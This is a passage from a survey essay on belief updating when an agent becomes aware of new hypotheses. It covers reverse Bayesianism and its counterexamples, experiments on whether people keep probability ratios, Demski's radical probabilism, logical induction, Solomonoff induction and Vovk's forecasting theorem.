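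Equal priors don't work in every case. Suppose the five results had been positive, negative, positive, positive, negative. The hypothesis that the strips were bound to give this sequence has a likelihood of 1, compared with about 0.005 for a careless kitchen, so with equal priors it would be 195 times as probable. Anyone can invent a hypothesis like this after seeing the results, and only a very low prior keeps its posterior probability low. The inspector has to judge for herself that this hypothesis is contrived and that contamination is not.

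One of Earman's objections was that a reserve for new theories leaves later ones with smaller and smaller shares. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that a reserve of no definite size can't run low, since the agent may think of τ as extremely close to 1 however many hypotheses it has already split off. They concede that the problem returns once τ has a value. But an agent that never fixes τ has only conditional credences in its hypotheses, as Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. The inspector can say that contamination is much more likely than carelessness, but not how likely contamination is, which she might want to know before deciding whether to close the restaurant.

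Earman also objected that drawing on a reserve leaves the probabilities of the old theories unchanged. Open-minded Bayesianism does better here, because the probability of carelessness falls from near certainty to 1.6%. But carelessness is 3.2 million times as probable as precautions both before and after the inspector thinks of contamination. The framework can therefore represent a revolution in which the new hypothesis becomes more probable than all the others, but not one that also changes how the old theories compare with one another. It also keeps the range of possible evidence fixed, and Wenmackers and Romeijn regard changes to that range as generally more radical than adding a hypothesis.

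### Counterexamples to preserving ratios

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that learning of a new hypothesis can reasonably change the relative credences of old propositions, and special relativity is one of their examples. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.1 that the measured speed of light is the same for all observers and 0.9 that it depends on how the observer is moving. The physicist then hears of special relativity, which implies that the speed is the same for everyone, and gives it a credence of 0.5. If the relative credences of the older theories stay the same, the credence in "the same for everyone" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and the credence in the alternative falls to 0.45, so the ratio between them changes from 1:9 to 11:9.

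This refutes the rule as a claim about the ratio between any two incompatible propositions, but not the conditional version, because the ratio is still 1:9 given that one of the older theories is true. Karni and Vierø avoid the problem because their new states are incompatible with the old ones, and Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid it by preserving ratios only between rival hypotheses. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in these settings.

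Their cinema example does count against the conditional version. A customer knows that tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and gives each genre a probability of 0.5. The customer then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner is unsophisticated, so easy seems likelier, say 0.8. If the customer expects a thriller with probability 0.7 when the language is easy and 0.3 when it is difficult, the credence in a thriller should rise to 0.62. But the new distinction only subdivides the old possibilities, which still cover the whole space, so the conditional version requires the credence to stay at 0.5.

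One reply is that the customer should have expected a thriller all along and is merely correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the customer couldn't have made the inference without first thinking of language difficulty. A second reply is that "the film is a thriller" expresses a different proposition once the customer can draw more distinctions, so the rule doesn't apply to it. They consider this ad hoc, and it would mean that the rule seldom applies in ordinary cases.

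A more promising reply divides the change into two stages. The customer first adds the new distinction and keeps the old ratios, then changes those ratios through ordinary learning, perhaps by Jeffrey's rule. Steele and Stefánsson object that the customer has nothing to learn from at the second stage. The reply may also leave the rule with little content, because if an unexplained second stage is always available, an agent can reach almost any credences without breaking the rule.

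Anna Mahtani's 2021 counterexamples raise a different problem. In one, an agent is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that coins of this kind always have a lion on the tails side, so she gives heads, tails and lion 0.5 each. Then she becomes aware that a few of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. If heads must stay as probable as both tails and lion, Stonehenge gets 0. More sensible credences would be 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. These credences also violate the conditional version of the rule. If the old space was "heads or tails", lion should have stayed at 0.5. If it was "heads or lion", the credence in heads given that space should be 1/2, but it is 5/9.

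In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds that the agent must revise its picture of the possibilities before any rule about credences can apply. In the coin case, the agent would presumably first have to settle that the old 0.5 belonged to tails and that lion is now only one form of tails. That seems right, but it means the agent makes the important decision before it uses the rule.

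### Do people keep the ratios?

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) tested the rule on 344 students. The participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, and estimated the probability of each prize, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn and poured its 15 balls into the first. The new balls were worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. The participants then estimated the probabilities again.

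The estimates for the two old prizes fell by between 7.5 and 13.6 percentage points on average, close to the true falls of 8 and 12. The ratio between them, whose true value was 0.67, changed by 0.04 or less on average in each of the four versions of the experiment. In one version the deviations leaned significantly to one side, though the average change there was only 0.007. Only 68 of 343 people followed the rule exactly by keeping the same ratio. Most of the others changed it slightly, some up and some down, which is why the average changes are close to zero.

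The experiment also gives evidence about whether people keep a reserve. In two versions, the experimenters warned participants that new kinds of ball might be added. Even so, 182 of the 193 people warned gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 100%.

In a second experiment, 174 students drew marbles one at a time from virtual urns and gave an explicit estimate for colours they had not yet seen. After correction for the number of tests, their estimates again did not depart significantly from constant ratios. But when a new colour appeared, their estimates for it and for the colours still unseen added up to more than their earlier estimate for unseen colours, so the new colour's share did not come entirely from that earlier estimate. This may be reasonable, since drawing a marble of a new colour is also evidence about how common that colour is.

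Reverse Bayesianism is hard to fault in the first experiment, because all the old balls stay in the urn. The published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a situation in which the old arrangement may have been replaced, and participants there eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one. People seem to keep the ratios between their old probabilities when they can see that the old arrangement is still part of the new one. Steele and Stefánsson put much the same limit on the rule.

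### Agents who expect to be surprised

Karni and Vierø (2014) modelled agents who anticipate discovering consequences they can't yet imagine. Such an agent has a credence that it will make such a discovery and a utility for whatever it might find, and its choices reveal both. The student, for example, might turn down a programme because it could lead to "something else". This gives the catch-all a number that describes how wary the agent is, but the model has no rule for how wary the agent should be.

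People often become aware of a possibility because somebody mentions it, and the mention can be evidence. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a client who hires a contractor without knowing everything that could affect the cost. If the client is unaware only of high costs, a high-cost contractor will mention them, because the client's offers would otherwise be too low to accept, but no contractor will mention low costs to a client who is unaware only of those. A client who hears about a new difficulty can therefore sometimes rule out cost levels she had already considered, so the paper keeps the ratios between her probabilities only for the levels that remain.

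Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, directly address what starting figure to give something new, though for values rather than credences. Their agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, sometimes enters a state it did not know existed. It gives that state the average value of the states it already knows. They prove that the agent's losses while learning are then comparable to those of the best existing methods, which don't face unknown states. But the proof assumes that, with high probability, unknown states are worth no more than the known average, so the starting figure again rests on an assumption about what the agent hasn't seen.

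In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) give the agent additional credences, conditional on events to which he gave probability zero, so he can still update where ordinary conditioning is undefined. Their example is a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and ended up with more cobras, because people had started to breed them. No causal model that the governor took seriously could explain this, so he updates using the additional credences. However, these credences are over a fixed, finite set of causal models, and Halpern and colleagues present them as an analyst's description of how the governor will react, not as beliefs he holds beforehand. He need not suspect that his hypotheses are incomplete.

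### Why radical probabilism is not enough

Jeffrey's rule uses the agent's old conditional credences, and the agent has none for a hypothesis it had not formulated. Steele and Stefánsson therefore say that Jeffrey's extension of conditioning doesn't help when awareness grows. A radical probabilist can answer that the agent needs no rule and may use its own judgment to decide how probable the new hypothesis is. But this answer permits any credence, so it doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which one to choose.

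The martingale condition also applies only to propositions that the agent can state at both times, and nobody in 1850 could have stated general relativity. The condition still constrains the agent's credences in hypotheses it already has. Suppose an agent with credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2 is sure that it will think of an incompatible rival tomorrow and give it a credence of 0.1, keeping the ratio between T1 and T2 unchanged. It then expects its credence in T1 to fall to 0.54, so by the martingale condition that credence should already be 0.54. Its credence in T2 should likewise be 0.36, which leaves 0.1 for a catch-all. So an agent that expects new hypotheses should reserve as much credence as it expects to give them. But the condition doesn't determine how much that should be, or which theory should get it.

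Even this assumes that T1 means the same thing today and tomorrow. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, show what happens when it doesn't, using two people discussing the price of oil. One thinks in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first person can't express. The closest ranges available are 80 to 100 dollars, which is too narrow, and 70 to 110, which is too wide. The first person's credences in these two ranges give only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the original statement.

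Guerdjikova and colleagues also intend their model to cover the earlier and later selves of one agent. An agent whose concepts change overnight may therefore have only a range of credences today to compare with tomorrow's credence. If tomorrow's proposition allows for something the agent can't yet conceive of, such as a negative oil price, no statement available today is broad enough to cover it, so there is no upper bound to calculate.

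## Demski's argument about agents whose hypotheses omit the true world (2016 to 2026)

Rules for adding a hypothesis don't help an agent until it thinks of the right one, which it may never do. Guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn usually assume realizability, meaning that the true world, or the true process behind the data, is among the agent's hypotheses. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski argued that no agent can count on realizability, and that ordinary conditioning can work badly when the assumption is false.

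Demski's target is dogmatic probabilism, the view that every rational change of belief is a case of conditioning. It has five parts:

- an agent has different beliefs at different times;
- its beliefs at any one time obey the laws of probability;
- it changes them only because of propositions it has observed, which Demski calls empiricism;
- it is certain of whatever it has observed;
- observing a proposition does not change the credences conditional on it, which is rigidity.

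Jeffrey showed that certainty and rigidity together amount to conditioning, and empiricism rules out any other change in belief. Radical probabilism drops these three assumptions and instead requires that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. The agent may still be certain of some things, since Demski considers giving up empiricism and rigidity the important step.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

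Jeffrey gave up certainty because of cases like the voice on the record. Demski's main reason for giving up empiricism is that people also change their minds by thinking. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably have a credence of 10% in this claim. After calculating it, they will be nearly certain whether the claim is true, although they have observed nothing new about the outside world. The laws of probability don't allow for this change, and Garber met the same difficulty when he tried to let physicists learn that a theory implies a known fact.

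Saying that the person conditions on the result of the calculation doesn't help either, because a coherent agent would already have known the result. Thinking can also leave a person uncertain, as when a quick test suggests that a number is very probably prime. Demski could not imagine being very interested in radical probabilism without this motivation, and was amazed that Jeffrey had arrived at it without such a motivation.

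Limits on computation are another reason to doubt realizability. The real world is too big for an agent inside it to write down. Physicists have compact theories, but nobody can use those theories directly to compute what they will experience next. Demski adds that two agents playing rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other perfectly. If each knew the other's move, each would choose the move that beats it, and they can't both win.

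The game shows only that perfect prediction is impossible. An agent could still have the hypothesis that its opponent plays each move with probability 1/3, and this may be the best forecast available. The defender of conditioning in Demski's post makes this reply and says that an agent's hypotheses don't need to include the true world, as long as one of them is better than the rest.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

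Demski's main example is a case with no best hypothesis. An agent gives a credence of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. The coin is in fact fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds are always 2 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails.

| Heads minus tails | Credence that the chance is 2/3 | Forecast for heads |
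|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | 33.4% |
| −1 | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66.6% |

With a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails returns to zero infinitely often, but it reaches larger and larger values between returns. After 10,000 flips it is typically around 100. By then the agent is almost certain of one false hypothesis, and later it will be almost certain of the other.

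This makes the agent's forecasts worse. A standard measure of a forecast's loss, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A constant forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit per flip. A forecast of 2/3 or 1/3 loses 0.585 bits when the side given probability 2/3 comes up and 1.585 when it doesn't, which averages 1.085 on a fair coin. The agent's forecasts are close to 1/3 or 2/3 almost all the time, so in the long run it loses about 0.085 bits per flip more than someone who always says 1/2.

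Demski says that the agent would do better if both credences settled at 1/2, which would make its forecast 1/2 as well. This is true for a fair coin, but if the chance of heads were 2/3, the agent ought to become confident of that. To tell the two situations apart, it would have to consider more than how its two hypotheses compare with each other.

A commenter asked whether the problem survives if the coin is not exactly fair. If the chance of heads were 0.500001, heads would eventually pull ahead for good, perhaps after hundreds of billions of flips, and the agent would settle on 2/3. But its forecasts would still lose about 0.085 bits per flip, so convergence alone would not help in this example. Demski replied that he worried more about an adversary who keeps a credence swinging by choosing what evidence the agent sees, and that in mathematics even an ordinary stream of evidence can do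 this.

The obvious remedy is to include a better hypothesis. If the agent had given the fair-coin hypothesis a probability of even one in a million, it would typically become more probable than the other two within a few hundred flips. An agent can also allow for every possible bias. Laplace's rule of succession does this by forecasting heads with probability (heads + 1)/(flips + 2).

Demski's answer is a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The probability of heads under Laplace's rule then swings forever between about 5/6 and 1/6. The defender can add the hypothesis that each flip usually matches the one before. Demski can then look for a sequence that defeats this too, but is not sure who would win in the end. This example is also less damaging than the first, because for most of each run Laplace's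 rule favours the side that is coming up, and by the end of every run it has lost fewer bits in total than a constant forecast of 1/2.

### Which bets count

Demski claims that radical probabilism demands convergence without assuming realizability. Skyrms's theorem says that an agent whose credences satisfy the martingale condition is certain they will settle, but this does not establish Demski's claim. The agent with two hypotheses updates by conditioning, so it already satisfies the condition. It is also certain that its credences will settle, because heads will eventually stay ahead of tails if the chance of heads is 2/3, and tails will eventually stay ahead if it is 1/3. Its credences swing forever only in a world to which it gave probability zero.

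Demski's argument relies on a bookie. Suppose the bookie buys a $1 ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis for 33 cents whenever tails lead by one, and sells it back for 67 cents when heads lead by one. With a fair coin, the bookie can repeat this trade infinitely often, and its profit grows without limit. But if the coin favours tails, the bookie will eventually buy a ticket that it never sells. The bookie therefore cannot be sure of a profit in advance, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense.

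When a reader raised this problem, Demski agreed that the bookie doesn't count if bookies must be guaranteed a profit, and pointed to a different proof of convergence, by Sandy Zabell. Another critic asked how a generalization of Bayesianism could offer guarantees that Bayesianism lacks. Demski accepted that the post was inconsistent, since radical probabilism loosens some requirements and adds others. The added requirement is that no strategy of a certain kind should make unlimited money from the agent in the actual world, even if the strategy risked a loss.

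### Logical induction

Logical induction makes this requirement precise. Like Jeffrey, Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. The credence in a sentence is the price at which anyone may buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, produces proofs. A trader is a procedure that produces a strategy each day for what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

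Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

A trader can profit even if no sentence is ever settled. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but can never prove which. A trader who buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could do this every day.

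The bookie's strategy counts under this criterion because its losses are limited and an efficient trader can carry it out. Every price must therefore converge. This result is stronger than Skyrms's theorem, which uses a similar trader to show only that the agent must give probability zero to endless swinging.

The theory covers sentences and a computable source of proofs, so the closest equivalent of a coin is a sequence such as the digits of π. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows, even if nobody supplies the hypothesis that the digits behave like random draws. If prices stay too high or too low, a trader can profit until they are corrected. The same kind of trading makes a logical inductor well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the sentences to which it gives 80% turn out true. An agent that assigns 2/3 to heads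 while a coin lands heads half the time is not well calibrated.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works through a list of all the efficient traders, lets more of them into the market each day, and limits how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which their combined trades can earn almost nothing at most, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

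The method doesn't need a true hypothesis because its traders don't have to model the whole world. A trader can work from a single pattern, such as one price that keeps swinging. But the list of traders and the language of the sentences are fixed at the start. The algorithm can discover a pattern that its designers never thought of, provided an efficient program can exploit the pattern and the original language can express it.

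Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so a credence may fluctuate for arbitrarily long before it settles.

Convergence also doesn't ensure that two agents will agree on a question that nothing ever settles. In 2025 Demski extended the market picture to such questions. In this picture, a source of certain evidence is like a trader with unlimited money who pushes a price to $1 or $0, while a less reliable source, such as a philosophical intuition, pushes it only part of the way. A critic objected that the final prices would then depend on the intuitions an agent began with.

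### Solomonoff induction's guarantee

Defenders of conditioning have a good answer to the charge that it predicts badly without realizability. They can point to Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that mixes all computable ways of predicting a sequence and gives simpler ones more prior weight. If a predictor has prior weight w, the mixture must give the data at least w times the probability that the predictor gave it. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed the predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a constant forecast of 1/2 with a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million flips, the two-hypothesis agent's loss would exceed that forecast's by about 85,000 bits.

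This guarantee holds no matter what produces the data. Demski conceded in discussion that Solomonoff induction does almost as well as any computable method even when the truth is not among its hypotheses, though it may never settle on one hypothesis. He did not know whether it is well calibrated or whether its credences about hidden causes converge.

The agent with two hypotheses has a guarantee of the same form, since its total loss can never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit. It predicts badly because both hypotheses do, so the problem in the coin case is mostly the short list of hypotheses, and conditioning makes good use of what is on it. But Solomonoff induction is not computable, and an agent with a shorter list has a guarantee only against the predictors on that list.

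*Radical Probabilism* also points out that the guarantee applies only when data arrive in a fixed order and only the forecast made just before each observation matters. Suppose the nth bit of a sequence is 1 if a theorem prover proves the nth sentence of arithmetic and 0 if it refutes it, and the agent learns each bit when the proof arrives. Demski says that Solomonoff induction will do poorly on this sequence, although a slightly faster copy of the same theorem prover would get each bit right just in time. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction for evidence that arrives in any order, and proved that, given unlimited time, it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction does.

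### Losing confidence in every hypothesis

People often lose confidence in a theory before they have a better one. Demski argues that this can be rational, and that conditioning represents it poorly because the lost credence moves to "none of the hypotheses I know", which has not predicted the data any better. The agent makes this shift using rules of thumb that have worked in the past.

Suppose 1,000 flips of the coin produce 500 heads. The two hypotheses predicted about 333 and 667, each give or take 15, so an ordinary statistical test would reject both. Conditioning only compares them with each other, and since they fit the data equally badly, it leaves the agent with a credence of 1/2 in each. Shimony's catch-all would help only if the agent knew the probability of the data given the catch-all, which nobody can supply.

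A commenter suggested a "Socratic" hypothesis, which represents "I don't know" by giving the same small probability to every observation. Its probabilities don't have to add up to 1. For example, it might give 0.48 to heads and 0.48 to tails. It would then lose 1.059 bits per flip, so on a fair coin it would slowly overtake both original hypotheses, which lose 1.085. If the coin's chance of heads were 2/3, the 2/3 hypothesis would lose only 0.918 bits per flip and easily outperform the Socratic one.

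The result depends on the number chosen. With 0.47 in place of 0.48, the Socratic hypothesis would never permanently overtake the others on a fair coin, and with 0.55 it would beat even the correct hypothesis about a 2/3 coin. Another commenter objected that there was no principled way to set the number. The proposal does replace the catch-all's missing likelihood with an explicit choice of how badly the known hypotheses must predict before the agent gives up on them.

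### Rival forecasters and sets of probabilities

Outside checks can also reveal that a forecaster's hypotheses are inadequate. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, considers two forecasters who repeatedly issue probabilities for the whole infinite future. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 against each, bets at the odds their forecasts imply, and may never go into debt. Vovk proves that the sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the two sets of forecasts converge or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. The theorem does not assume a true process behind the data.

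In a simplified version with one flip at a time, one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3 and the other always gives 1/2. The sceptic uses a separate sum of money to bet against each forecaster, favouring the outcome that the other forecaster considers more likely than that one does. If the coin lands heads, the sum for betting against the first forecaster is multiplied by 0.879 and the sum for betting against the second by 1.172. If it lands tails, the factors are 1.243 and 0.828. Either way, the product of the two sums grows by about 3% per flip, so they cannot both stay small. If the coin is fair, only the sum for betting against the 2/3 forecaster tends to grow.

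Under an older theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, forecasts also converge, but only in the opinion of one of the forecasters. It requires the first forecaster to give probability zero to any event that the second gives probability zero. Vovk's version removes this condition and tests the forecasts against what happens. However, two forecasters with the same inadequate hypotheses could agree perfectly and learn nothing from the comparison. Vovk's theorem also doesn't indicate how long convergence will take.

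Vovk extends the result to radical probabilism, where the forecasters may never learn any outcome for certain. If two forecasters never change their forecasts, the sceptic can't win anything from either, however much they disagree. Vovk therefore adds the condition that their probabilities for each finite sequence of outcomes converge, and proves that their forecasts for the whole future then converge too, unless the sceptic discredits one of them.

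Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens realizability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. A hypothesis might be only that the chance of heads on every flip is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A fair coin fits this description, and so does a coin whose chance of heads varies within those limits in a way the agent could never compute. The true process must still belong to one of the agent's sets, and the worst-case rule can make the agent reject favorable bets. An agent relying on this hypothesis would refuse to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, although the ticket is worth 50 cents if the coin is fair.
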